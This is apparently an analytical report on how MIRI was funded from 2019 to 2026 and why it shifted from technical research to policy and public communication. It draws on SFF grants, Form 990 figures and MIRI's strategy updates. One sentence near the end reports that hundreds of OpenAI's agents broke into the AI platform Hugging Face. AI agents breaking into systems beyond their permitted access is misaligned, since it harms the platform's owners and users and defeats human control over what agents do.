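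The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) calculates what the same evaluators would have done with a larger budget. Another $5M would have brought MIRI $30,000, and another $15M would have brought it $160,000. MIRI's share of that $15M would have been about 1%, compared with nearly 5% of the actual round. The evaluation organisation METR would have received $1.21M of the $15M. The few evaluators who wanted to fund MIRI had thus already given it most of what they thought it could use well.

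### The hosted projects

SFF also recommended grants for AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program, two projects that MIRI hosts, but these grants do not fund MIRI's own work.

| Round | AI Impacts | Eisenstat Research Program |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $70,000 | |
| First half of 2020 | $60,000 | |
| First half of 2021 | $303,000 | |
| Second half of 2022 | $546,000 | |
| Second half of 2023 | $341,000 | |
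| 2024 | | $103,000 |
| 2025 | | $593,000 |
| 2026, main round | $351,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,671,000** | **$1,196,000** |

Some of this money came from funders other than Tallinn. McCaleb gave AI Impacts $102,000 over two rounds, and the Future of Life Institute gave it $162,000 in 2023. Dustin Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a funder in 2026, provided $674,000 of that year's $851,000. Some of the money also went through another charity, Ashgro, which received half of the 2025 Eisenstat grant and an unstated part of the 2024 one. The remaining money, about $2.5M, went through MIRI.

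Adding up SFF's list by receiving charity therefore gives a total of about $5M for MIRI, twice what it received for its own work. For 2021 to 2023, the list has $1.19M in grants with MIRI as the receiving charity, all of it for AI Impacts. Someone who saw only the charity's name would wrongly think that Tallinn and SFF had steadily supported MIRI after Open Philanthropy stopped.

MIRI's own figures may have the same problem. Its April 2026 list of top contributors credits SFF with $3,372,000, which is $828,000 more than SFF's list has for MIRI itself. The difference is most likely grants for projects MIRI hosted. Tallinn's grants to AI Impacts in 2022 and 2023 and the 2024 grant to the Eisenstat programme add up to exactly $828,000, but the match could be a coincidence because there are so many grants to combine.

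The Eisenstat programme had broader support among the evaluators than MIRI itself did. In 2025 it received $251,000 from the Main Track, $195,000 from the Freedom Track and $147,000 from the simulated average evaluator, which gave MIRI nothing. The evaluators therefore had no general objection to sending money through MIRI's accounts.

### BERI's grants and Tallinn's other gifts

BERI gave MIRI money separately from SFF. It granted $100,000 in 2017 and $300,000 in 2020, and MIRI announced the $300,000 grant together with Open Philanthropy's last and largest grant. By November 2021, MIRI had credited BERI with a total of $1,101,000. The remaining $701,000 came from other grants.

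In 2020 MIRI received $883,000 through SFF's recommendations and $300,000 from BERI. If all of BERI's money that year came originally from Tallinn, he was the source of up to $1.14M, excluding McCaleb's $40,000. That was probably the most Tallinn gave MIRI in any year before the 2025 pledge.

Tallinn can also give to MIRI directly, though his direct gifts up to November 2021 probably totaled only about $262,000. Those gifts, everything BERI gave MIRI, and the SFF money from Tallinn and SFF's own fund add up to about $3.9M. This total probably overstates Tallinn's part because BERI had other donors.

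Direct gifts after November 2021 are harder to estimate because Tallinn gives a good deal outside SFF. His overview for 2024 put the grants funded by his donations at $51M, while SFF's list and round totals account for only about $39M from him that year. Some of the difference may be due to the timing of payments. But MIRI wrote at the end of 2024 that its last major support had come in 2020 and 2021, so a large direct gift from Tallinn from 2022 to 2024 is unlikely.

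### Why the sums were small from 2021 to 2024

SFF had plenty of money. It distributed about $80M from 2021 to 2023, including $9.6M through a separate programme called Lightspeed Grants. Its evaluators were also willing to fund organisations with close ties to MIRI. The two largest grants in the first round of 2021, of more than $1M each, went to two of these, the Center for Applied Rationality and LessWrong.

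At least for the first two or three years, MIRI's large reserves are a better explanation, and they also better explain why Open Philanthropy didn't make a new grant. Evaluators have to estimate how much good the next dollar would do, so even one who admired MIRI might have seen little value in giving it more while it had enough money for years of spending and no settled plan.

MIRI may not have applied at all. The evaluator who complained about the S-process wrote that the second round of 2021 had more money than good places to put it. Every evaluator would have returned a substantial part of the budget if they had been in sole charge, and an applicant mostly had to persuade one person that funding it was better than doing nothing. This evaluator had looked for more organisations to encourage, and guessed that the strong ones that hadn't applied didn't need the money. Their long account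 of the applicants doesn't mention an application from MIRI, but it leaves some applicants unnamed.

Under those conditions, an organisation as well known as MIRI would probably have received something if it had asked. The evaluator was sympathetic to Yudkowsky's views on AI and regretted not giving more to the Topos Institute, another group doing difficult mathematics. It is therefore more likely that MIRI didn't apply than that all six evaluators turned it down. But this evidence covers only one of the six rounds. SFF publishes the grants it recommends but not the unsuccessful applicants, so its records don't show whether MIRI applied in the others.

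MIRI certainly took part in the 2024 round. It still had about $16M, and SFF did not publish how much MIRI had asked for, but $54,000 would have covered only a few days of its spending. The evaluators were willing to fund policy and communications work at other organizations, recommending $1.6M for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on AI policy, and $586,000 for Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI behaviour to the public and policymakers. The Main Track provided nearly all of the first grant and all of the second. Its evaluators may have thought MIRI had enough money, or they may have doubted that MIRI would be good at work it had only recently taken up.

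Tallinn's own priorities probably aren't the reason. He publishes a statement of them, which guides SFF's evaluators but doesn't bind them. His grants in 2024 included about $2.7M for hardware that could help enforce rules on how people use AI chips, a subject close to MIRI's technical governance research. In 2026 he gave about $1M to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, so he is willing to fund a group whose demands are as strong as MIRI's.

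Tallinn also did not have to accept the evaluators' recommendations. He could change the final amounts in the 2024 round, and SFF lets its funders make grants that the S-process did not support. The Initiative Committee also gave away about $16.6M of his money that year without requiring applications. It gave $1.72M to Lightcone Infrastructure and nothing to MIRI.

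## What paid for MIRI from 2021 to 2025?

Two cryptocurrency gifts in May 2021, together worth about $20M, made up nearly two-thirds of the new money MIRI could spend from 2021 to 2025. SFF's grants made up about 8%, even when counted generously. From 2022, MIRI received little new money and funded its work mainly from its reserves.

### The two gifts of May 2021

The larger gift came from an anonymous cryptocurrency investor who had already given MIRI $1.01M in ether. MIRI dated the earlier gift to 2017 when it announced the new one, but its list of largest donors shows the investor giving in 2018.

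This time the investor gave 3,001 MKR, tokens that let their holders vote on how to run MakerDAO. MakerDAO is a project on Ethereum that issues a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady price. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The investor let MIRI spend at most $2.5M of this a year from 2021 to 2024, which left $5,592,829 for 2025.

Vitalik Buterin surprised MIRI with a gift of 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, the day before MIRI announced both donations. MIRI mentioned no limit on when it could spend this money. Together, the two gifts were worth about $5M more than everything Open Philanthropy had awarded MIRI since 2016.

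The yearly limit on the larger gift never forced MIRI to spend less. At the end of 2021 it had $15.6M that it could spend freely, according to a copy of its balance sheet published by the data site Intellispect. That amount fell each year but was still $9M at the end of 2024, more than a year's spending.

### Income, spending and reserves

American charities report their finances to the tax authority each year on Form 990. The table's figures for 2019 to 2024 come from ProPublica's page of MIRI's filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The 2024 figures match MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025). The last row comes from MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*, which, unlike Form 990, counts changes in the value of unsold investments as revenue. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed.

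| Year | Revenue | Gifts and grants | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.76M | $4.55M | $6.05M | $8.62M |
| 2020 | $7.84M | $7.63M | $7.72M | $9.56M |
| 2021 | $25.56M | $25.77M | $6.81M | $29.61M |
| 2022 | $1.91M | $1.60M | $5.33M | $23.76M |
| 2023 | $1.86M | $1.20M | $6.88M | $19.66M |
| 2024 | $1.53M | $0.60M | $6.51M | $15.24M |
| 2025 | $4.58M | $2.29M | $7.66M | $12.37M |

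MIRI's exact revenue for 2021 was $25,558,423, which was less than that year's gifts and grants because MIRI lost $495,133 on assets it sold. Nearly all of the loss seems to have come from the MKR tokens. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2024* (2025) lists $6,085,297 in time-restricted money left after four years, during which MIRI used $10M of the anonymous gift. MIRI must therefore have first recorded the gift at $16,085,297, $492,468 more than the tokens sold for.

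At their recorded value, the two gifts made up 79% of MIRI's gifts and grants for 2021. MIRI's gifts and grants for 2020 came to less than Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant alone, so MIRI must have recorded part of that grant later. Half of the grant, $3.85M, probably counted toward 2021, which leaves about $1.5M from everyone else that year.

These records are consistent with MIRI's statement that it spent between $5.4M and $7.7M a year from 2019 to 2024. The figure for 2022, the lowest year, is slightly higher in the audited accounts than in the tax filing because the auditors counted $32,530 of donated office space as an expense.

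MIRI expected to spend about $7.1M in 2025 and to end the year with $10M if it received no further donations. It spent $7.66M and ended the year with about $12M available, including money from its December fundraiser.

### Living on reserves

MIRI spent about $26.6M from 2022 to 2025, according to its audited accounts. Its net assets fell by $17.2M in that time, so its reserves covered about 65% of the spending. New gifts and grants came to $5.7M, or 21%. Investments brought in $2.6M, slightly more than SFF recommended for MIRI's own work from 2020 to 2025. Most of the remaining $1M or so came from book income, donated office space and fees from organisations that shared MIRI's office.

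Some of the $5.7M was for hosted projects. In 2023 MIRI received $1.2M in gifts and grants, but donors had restricted $921,000 of it, apparently all to AI Impacts. That left about $280,000 for MIRI's own work in 2023, and the equivalent amount in 2024 was about $286,000. MIRI spent roughly $12M on its own work over those two years, so these donations would have covered less than three weeks of that spending each year.

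Hosted projects also raised MIRI's reported spending. MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2023* (2024) lists changes in restricted funds that imply it spent about $993,000 on AI Impacts in 2023. Its own work therefore cost closer to $6M than $7M that year.

### Did MIRI rely on Tallinn and SFF?

The table below separates the year donors awarded money from the years MIRI could spend it, and covers only MIRI's own work. It excludes the $9.6M that MIRI held at the end of 2020, except for SFF's 2020 grants. It counts those in full, as if MIRI had saved all of that money for later, which favours SFF.

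| Source | Awarded | When MIRI could spend it | Usable in 2021–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $7.70M in 2020 | 2020 and 2021 | about $3.85M | 12% |
| Anonymous investor | $15.59M in 2021 | Up to $2.5M a year in 2021–2024, the rest in 2025 | $15.59M | 51% |
| Vitalik Buterin | $4.38M in 2021 | From 2021 | $4.38M | 14% |
| SFF, nearly all from Tallinn | $0.88M in 2020, $0.05M in 2024, $1.61M in 2025 | From the year of each award; the 2025 pledge only once matched | at most $2.54M | 8% |
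| Other donors | 2021–2025 | Mostly on receipt | roughly $4.5M | 15% |

The figure for other donors is an estimate because MIRI's accounts do not identify donors. It is what remains after subtracting the grants in the other rows and the money that seems to have been for hosted projects.

Without the two cryptocurrency gifts, MIRI would have run out of money around the end of 2023 unless it had found other donors or cut its spending. It did not rely on Tallinn and SFF in these years, since it would still have had at least $9.8M at the end of 2025 without SFF's $2.54M.

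Even 8% probably overstates SFF's share. MIRI must have spent some of the 2020 grants before 2021, and most of the 2025 pledge seems to have arrived too late to pay for that year's work. MIRI reported $3.4M from its December 2025 fundraiser, including the match. But its accounts for all of 2025 include only about $1.9M in unrestricted gifts and grants, so it must have recorded at least $1.4M of that $3.4M in 2026.

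Direct gifts from Tallinn don't change the result either. His total in MIRI's list of top contributors rose by $546,000 between the November 2021 and April 2026 versions, exactly the amount he gave AI Impacts in the second half of 2022, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Even if all of it had been for MIRI's own work, he and SFF together would have provided only about 10% of the new money. BERI's total did not change.

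The Future of Life Institute's total rose by $162,000, again exactly the amount of its grant to AI Impacts. The lists therefore seem to include money for hosted projects, which makes it more likely that Open Philanthropy's increase of nearly $1.2M was also for AI Impacts. MIRI recorded about $2.3M in grants and contracts from 2022 to 2024, separately from ordinary donations. SFF's two rounds of funding for AI Impacts in late 2022 and late 2023 account for only $887,000 of that, so the rest could include the Open Philanthropy money.

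The same list may help explain why people thought MIRI depended on Tallinn. It includes only donors who want public recognition, so MIRI's largest donor, the anonymous investor, is missing. SFF, Tallinn and BERI are third, fourth and fifth, behind Open Philanthropy and Buterin. A reader who knew that Tallinn funded most of SFF's grants and provided much of BERI's money could easily conclude that he had taken over from Open Philanthropy.

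The common account is closest to the truth for new awards after 2021. SFF's 2024 and 2025 grants made up about a third of the new money that donors promised for MIRI's own work from 2022 to 2025. But nearly all of SFF's share was the 2025 pledge, and new awards paid for only a small part of MIRI's work in those years.

### Why MIRI held no fundraiser for six years

MIRI aims to hold enough money to cover two years of spending. At the end of 2020 it had $9.6M and was probably still due about $3.85M from Open Philanthropy. Together these would have lasted almost exactly two years at the rate it spent in 2021, so it had little need to run a fundraiser even before the cryptocurrency gifts.

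At the end of 2021, MIRI's net assets were five and a half times its 2022 spending. Measured the same way against the following year's spending, they fell to about three and a half times at the end of 2022, three times at the end of 2023 and two times at the end of 2024. MIRI held its next fundraiser in December 2025, when it expected to fall below its target.

Cutting back the research also delayed that fundraiser. If MIRI had kept spending at its 2020 rate of $7.7M a year, it would have spent about $4M more from 2022 to 2025, and its reserves would have fallen below two years of spending during 2024.

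During the long gap between fundraisers, MIRI changed its strategy. Without a new fundraiser, it had less information about who supported its current work.

### The risks of depending on cryptocurrency donors

Donors who hold cryptocurrency can afford to give much more when prices are high, so their largest gifts tend to come at the same time and then stop. In early 2026 MIRI wrote that it had received substantial support from such donors in boom years, and that falling prices in late 2025 might have reduced their giving to its latest fundraiser. It had offered a similar explanation for its weak 2019 fundraiser.

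The records fit this pattern. MIRI's gifts and grants fell from $25.8M in 2021 to $1.6M in 2022 and $0.6M in 2024. Buterin's total in the list of top contributors was $5,411,216 in both November 2021 and April 2026. Jed McCaleb's total didn't change either. But MIRI didn't need to ask these donors for money for most of that period, so falling prices may not be the main reason they gave nothing more.

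MIRI also risked losing money if tokens fell in price before it sold them. It lost about $492,000 on the MKR, which was only 3% of the gift but nearly as much as MIRI received for its own work in 2023 and 2024 combined. After that it kept very little cryptocurrency. At the end of 2022 it held about $127,000 worth, nearly all in lumens, the currency of McCaleb's Stellar network.

MIRI's reserves were mostly in cash and shares, so they depended much more on the stock market. In 2022 its investments lost $2.1M, more than it received in gifts and grants that year. They gained about $4.8M over the next three years.

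MIRI also faced the risk that a donor might go bankrupt or face criminal charges. Open Philanthropy's partnership with Ben Delo had ended in 2020 after he was criminally charged, though MIRI lost no money. Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm that went bankrupt in November 2022, had given MIRI only $132,226.

The greater risk was that so much of the money came from one person whose next gift MIRI could not predict. The limit on yearly spending made the anonymous gift work like a five-year grant. Its last instalment, $5.59M, was by far the largest and equalled 73% of MIRI's 2025 spending. None of the time-restricted money was left at the end of that year, and MIRI expected to spend about $8M in 2026.

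## Why did MIRI turn from research to policy and public communication?

MIRI's leaders lost hope in their main research programme at the end of 2020, more than two years before they found anything to replace it. They made policy their priority in 2023, after ChatGPT came out and politicians and the public took warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI had enough money to change direction without asking a funder, but there is little evidence that money caused the change.

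### The private research programme

MIRI's private programme, which it began in 2017 alongside agent foundations, failed. The programme had grown out of ideas from Yudkowsky, Soares and Benja Fallenstein.

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections that developers use to train neural networks. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely useful, but whose design let people see how a system reasons and choose what it aims for. It didn't expect to match ordinary machine learning for speed or convenience. Its staff built software to test their ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. MIRI could now hire more widely, because good engineers could speed up this work, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare type of mathematician.

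Soares called the goal "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. At ten, he couldn't understand how infinity plus eight could still be infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. By twenty he could think about it clearly, because later mathematicians had developed better concepts. He believed people who talked about "aiming" an AI at a goal were still as confused as the mathematicians of 1700 had been about infinity.

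MIRI kept the results private partly because Soares could not tell whether a good theory of safe AI would also help people build dangerous AI. The theory might be like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors by calculating with upper and lower limits but doesn't make computers faster. Publishing it would then be harmless. But it might instead be like probability theory, which was central to the invention of machine learning. Researchers who worried about this had also been avoiding promising ideas, and they reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

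Soares expected the secrecy to make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and raise money. He wrote that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier, and that the policy now seemed workable partly because funding was less of a constraint. Money therefore affected MIRI's strategy in 2018 by making it freer to do research that donors couldn't see.

He was just as firm that MIRI should stay out of public persuasion. He thought that plenty of people were already trying to influence the field and that MIRI was better at research.

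Two years later Soares reported that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope for it to keep it as their main work, according to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). Soares didn't know whether MIRI had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong, but he thought the work was going too slowly to be ready before advanced AI arrived. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the programme and others explored different ideas.

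Because the work was private, outsiders can't judge which of his explanations is right. Abram Demski, who worked on agent foundations at MIRI, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that secret research lacks the feedback public research gets. He thought this slowed it down considerably, though some at MIRI disagreed. It had also never been clear to him what was supposed to happen if MIRI discovered something good enough.

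MIRI continued its agent foundations research after 2020, and its favourite public results from 2020 were on related subjects. Scott Garrabrant devised a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel worked on how to reason when the true explanation may not be among the ones under consideration. MIRI kept the agent foundations team the same size and did not try to expand it.

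### Two years without a plan

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan and writing down why it thought the situation was so bad. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't see "a way out through hard work alone". His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* gave many reasons to expect that the first AI much more capable than people would kill everyone.

In these writings, MIRI's leaders were as pessimistic about the rest of the field as about MIRI. They thought most safety researchers were working on side issues or had assumed away the hardest parts of the problem. They also warned against adopting hopeful assumptions just to keep going. They expected any breakthrough to come from somewhere surprising, and thought people who had stayed realistic would be better placed to use it.

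Soares later said that morale at MIRI had been low in those years and that he, at least, had not seen many hopeful paths. MIRI's newsletter stopped in July 2022 and resumed in April 2024.

Many people at MIRI had also long believed that they shouldn't talk too much about how powerful AI could become, because that would encourage others to build it faster. By the end of 2022, so many companies were building it that silence no longer seemed to help, and MIRI's staff had joined calls for AI developers to stop. They did so mostly on principle, and began to hope only later that governments might act.

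### The article in *Time*

In March 2023, *Time* published Yudkowsky's article "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable AI systems. Countries would enforce the ban under an international agreement. The article was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week.

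The most controversial passage was about using airstrikes against data centres that broke the ban. Gretta Duleba, who became MIRI's communications manager that year and had helped edit the draft, later called the wording a mistake. She said MIRI would have made the meaning clearer if it had foreseen how people would take it.

But the general reaction encouraged MIRI. Its staff were used to people in the technology industry dismissing their arguments, and found people outside it much more willing to listen. That spring, hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

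In October 2023, MIRI (2023) announced that research was no longer its top priority. Malo Bourgon, who had managed its daily operations for years, replaced Soares as its head. The next month, Bourgon took part in a forum for United States senators, which Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. In his *Written statement* to the forum, Bourgon (2023) still introduced MIRI as a research nonprofit that studied the technical challenges of making very capable AI safe.

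### The strategy of January 2024

MIRI (2024) set out the new strategy in full in its mission and strategy update the following January. Its first priority was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than people until researchers understood such systems far better and could keep them away from reckless users. Public communication came second, mainly as a means to that agreement, and research came third.

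Bourgon, who wrote the update, gave two main reasons. MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about governments because of how the public and politicians had responded in 2023.

He wrote that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to. A small change in the odds can justify a large change in strategy when all the odds are poor. Suppose MIRI had once given research a 10% chance of preventing a disaster and a political halt a 2% chance. If it now put them at 3% and 5%, it should switch to politics, even though it would still expect to fail.

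MIRI wanted governments that weren't ready for a halt to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to quickly stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they changed their minds. Bourgon also thought early policy work could be useful if a serious but survivable AI accident alarmed people.

This argument depended heavily on how soon human-level AI would arrive. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was nine years. The average was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52 years.

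MIRI still planned to fund some technical research, on the theory that a halt would give the research time to succeed. Soares and Yudkowsky were more doubtful about this than some of their colleagues. They thought people shouldn't attempt the problem at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans more intelligent.

Bourgon's colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote. She accepted that campaigning could help in the short term, but thought MIRI's real strength in the longer term was research. She wanted technical work, preferably with experiments, that would persuade scientific advisers in government and decision-makers at AI companies. She also expected to achieve more by influencing the companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

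MIRI had made larger changes of direction before. Yudkowsky and his co-founders originally wanted it to bring about superhuman AI as fast as possible, because he assumed a more intelligent being would be more moral. He decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute started working on how to make such AI safe.

### The new teams

In May 2024, Duleba published MIRI's communications strategy (MIRI, 2024). Its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development (work on the most advanced systems) worldwide. She expected compromise to weaken ordinary legislation until it was useless. She thought politicians would pass strong enough laws only if they really understood that the technology would kill them and their children.

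MIRI's main audience was therefore policymakers and their staff, followed by the advisers they trust, especially those with national security experience. MIRI also wanted to reach voters, because elected politicians try to please them. It did not expect to convince most AI experts and did not think it needed to.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic. She replied that many organisations were already doing that, and that some of their staff privately agreed with MIRI but said something milder in public. She thought audiences could tell when someone was trying to manage their reactions, and that a softened message would never win support for such a drastic measure. She accepted that being blunt might lose MIRI some invitations.

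Duleba planned to start with material that would last for years, including a new website, a short book and a detailed online reference. MIRI would then use shorter pieces and interviews to respond to the news and lead people to this material. It would not organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI behaviour, because it thought other groups were better at both. It also hoped to rely less on Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were limited.

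The technical governance team was new too. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) introduced it and repeated that the goal was to slow AI down long enough to find a realistic way forward. The team studies practical questions, such as whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run by monitoring computer chips. Some of its first work answered official requests for advice, including one on how the American government should buy AI, which MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) mentioned.

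As an American charity, MIRI could spend only part of its budget, including staff time, on influencing legislation, so it gave technical advice to allied groups that could lobby more freely. In December 2024, a member of its communications team commented under a post by Roko, a forum user, that MIRI did some work in Washington within these limits. The staff member added that the year had looked quiet from outside largely because of the effort of changing strategy.

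### The agent foundations researchers leave

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. Senior staff had considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group that MIRI would host with its own restricted funding, as it had done with AI Impacts. They decided instead to part ways. Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that the preceding discussions had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year.

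A reader of MIRI's announcement asked what a halt would be for if nobody used the extra time to solve the problem. In the comments on *MIRI updates* (2024), Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that MIRI still sponsored some research on alignment, or how to give AI the right goals, and would probably sponsor more. But its leaders collectively did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it. Bensinger personally thought it was good that the research existed.

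Some outsiders saw advantages in the split. One had drafted an open letter against it but changed their mind after talking to the team. A separate organisation could set its own agenda and raise its own money, instead of depending on an employer that had lost hope in the work. Another thought the researchers might more easily get grants from people who disliked MIRI's politics.

More than a month after leaving MIRI, Demski still had no grant, and he invited readers to support him through Patreon, a site for small monthly payments. He was still working on self-modifying AI, an old MIRI subject. Several former MIRI researchers applied to SFF through a new group, the Agent Foundations Field Network, but got only relatively small amounts. Agent foundations research continued outside MIRI partly with SFF's money, and the researchers mostly applied for funding individually. MIRI later hosted the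 Eisenstat Research Program, though, which SFF also supported.

### The book and the draft agreement

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, argues that a superintelligent AI trained by today's methods would end up with goals nobody intended and would almost certainly wipe out humanity. MIRI reported that the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its endorsers included the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Some reviewers called it essential reading and others dismissed it.

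MIRI published a draft treaty on the book's website at the same time, and the governance team then expanded it into a fuller draft of an international agreement. The drafts were meant to show that a worldwide halt was feasible. In a related paper, the team compared four ways governments might respond to AI that was about to surpass people, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

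The team also took part in the working groups that advised on the European Union's code of practice for AI in 2024 and 2025. Late in 2025, Bourgon testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and team member Aaron Scher spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how to verify what countries are doing with AI.

In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up the book at a congressional hearing, according to MIRI (2026). Yudkowsky and Soares joined other researchers in briefing Senator Bernie Sanders, who released a video of the meeting. In April, Sanders held an online forum on AI as a threat to human existence and said he knew of "no serious discussion" of it in the Senate. MIRI had gained sympathetic listeners, but his remark suggests that Congress was still far from supporting the treaty MIRI wanted.

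MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service that June. The service covers jobs, privacy and other everyday concerns as well as extinction, and MIRI hopes that people who come for the everyday concerns will stay for its main argument. That spring MIRI also published an article in The Hill, a newspaper about American politics, urging the United States to lead a global halt. The book was on sale in seven other languages, and a machine learning conference had accepted six of the governance team's papers for a workshop. The MIRI Technical Governance Team has since published a guide to verifying how people use AI chips and a method for predicting whether an AI accident would move society to act, both on its *MIRI TGT Blog*.

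MIRI has followed some parts of its 2024 plan better than others. Soares and Bourgon made most of the public appearances that MIRI listed in mid-2026, so it has come to rely less on Yudkowsky, as planned. However, it has moved closer to protest, and in March 2026 it advertised a march in San Francisco where Soares planned to speak. Most of the research in its 2026 budget was governance work, although it still supported a small amount of technical safety work.

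Soares reached a larger audience in the autumn of 2026. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, traced this to September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by 2030. Weeks earlier, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. MIRI can't take much credit for the resignation, because when Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before, Soares suggested that he organise his colleagues instead of quitting. Soares said he was "super glad" that Coxon ignored this advice.

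### Critics of the message

Wei Dai thought MIRI was overconfident again. In 2011 he had argued that it was too confident of solving the problem of safe AI quickly, and in 2024 he thought it was too confident that nobody could solve it in time. He still favoured a pause in AI development. He put the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals at about 50%, and thought the future could easily go badly even if people solved that problem. But he worried that if researchers seemed to make progress over the next few years, the public wouldn't be able to tell whether it was real, and MIRI could lose its credibility and discredit everyone else who wanted a pause.

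A MIRI employee answered that people should trust MIRI less if its predictions turned out wrong. They also said its case didn't rest entirely on how hard the problem was. They argued that a politician can check that the problem is still unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it, and that those facts are alarming enough. But the employee admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they thought researchers could solve the problem in time. Dai's objection therefore concerned a belief that MIRI's strategy depended on.

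He also suggested warning people that humans can't be trusted with such powerful technology even if it works as intended. The employee thought this could backfire, because a government that fears bad people with AI may decide to build it first, and MIRI wants to stop that race.

Others thought MIRI had given up on research too early. One commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to AI safety, many of them with similar assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, before Einstein showed that they didn't need it. The lack of progress in AI safety might likewise mean that everyone had started from the wrong ideas. Another commenter said that MIRI's despair had demoralised young people who might have worked on the problem. Someone replied that an organisation should do what it believes will work,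 and shouldn't pretend to be hopeful to motivate others.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticized the book on different grounds, arguing in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offered almost no empirical evidence for their central claims. They published the essay on the website of Mechanize, which wants to automate human work, so they had an interest in the book being wrong. One reader objected that nobody can observe a superintelligence before it exists, so any warning has to rely partly on reasoning. That is true, but it doesn't justify the near certainty in the book's title. Evidence from existing systems could still show whether training tends to produce goals that developers didn't intend.

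A related complaint was that MIRI seldom answered its best-informed critics. One commenter warned that AI researchers who did not believe MIRI might respond to an American ban by moving to a country that allowed their work. Another thought MIRI should spend its time on officials who were new to the subject and had different questions. Duleba's strategy gave some support to both views. Under it, MIRI would put policymakers first but keep talking to technical audiences, on the grounds that only they could hold MIRI to a high standard.

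MIRI has stayed blunt. In the interview Gioino reported, Soares said there was a more than 50% chance that humanity has less than ten years left. He also said he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if those centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence.

### Did money cause the change?

The order of events is strong evidence that a lack of money did not cause the change. MIRI reported the failure of its research in December 2020, at the end of a well-funded year and with another year of Open Philanthropy's last grant left. Five months later it received the two cryptocurrency gifts, which could have paid for several more years of research at the old rate, but it continued to scale back. When it announced the new priorities in October 2023, it had about $20M.

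In its update at the end of 2024, MIRI was still unsure whether donors would support the new work. If it had changed its strategy to please funders, it would probably have found out what they wanted first.

Some evidence does suggest that funding may have influenced the change. Neither Open Philanthropy nor SFF awarded anything for MIRI's own work from 2021 to 2023, so MIRI had no large research grant to lose by changing course. In the same 2024 update, MIRI wrote that the new strategy might be easier to fund than its research had been, because the argument was simpler and extinction from AI had become a more familiar idea. But it wrote this almost a year after publishing the strategy, and it thought the strategy might instead be harder to fund.

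Secrecy had also left MIRI with little research to show donors. In late 2025 a reader of its fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025) asked for a list of what it had produced and spent over several years. The reader thought hiding most of the work might suit a few large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. MIRI would have faced the same objection in 2023 if it had needed money for more research. It didn't, so this was at most a minor reason for the change.

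Money may have mattered more when MIRI parted with the agent foundations team. In the first half of 2024, it was hiring for its new teams and expected its reserves to fall below two years of spending by year's end. Keeping the researchers would have left less money for the new work. But MIRI also considered and rejected hosting them with separate funding, which would have cost it much less.

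## Who is paying for the new work?

Dustin Moskovitz gave $10M, about 61% of the $16.3M that MIRI raised between December 2025 and early 2026. The rest came from an anonymous donor, about 350 people who gave to MIRI's December fundraiser, and Jaan Tallinn, who matched most of their donations through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI credits the $10M to Moskovitz himself, not to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

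### What MIRI asked for

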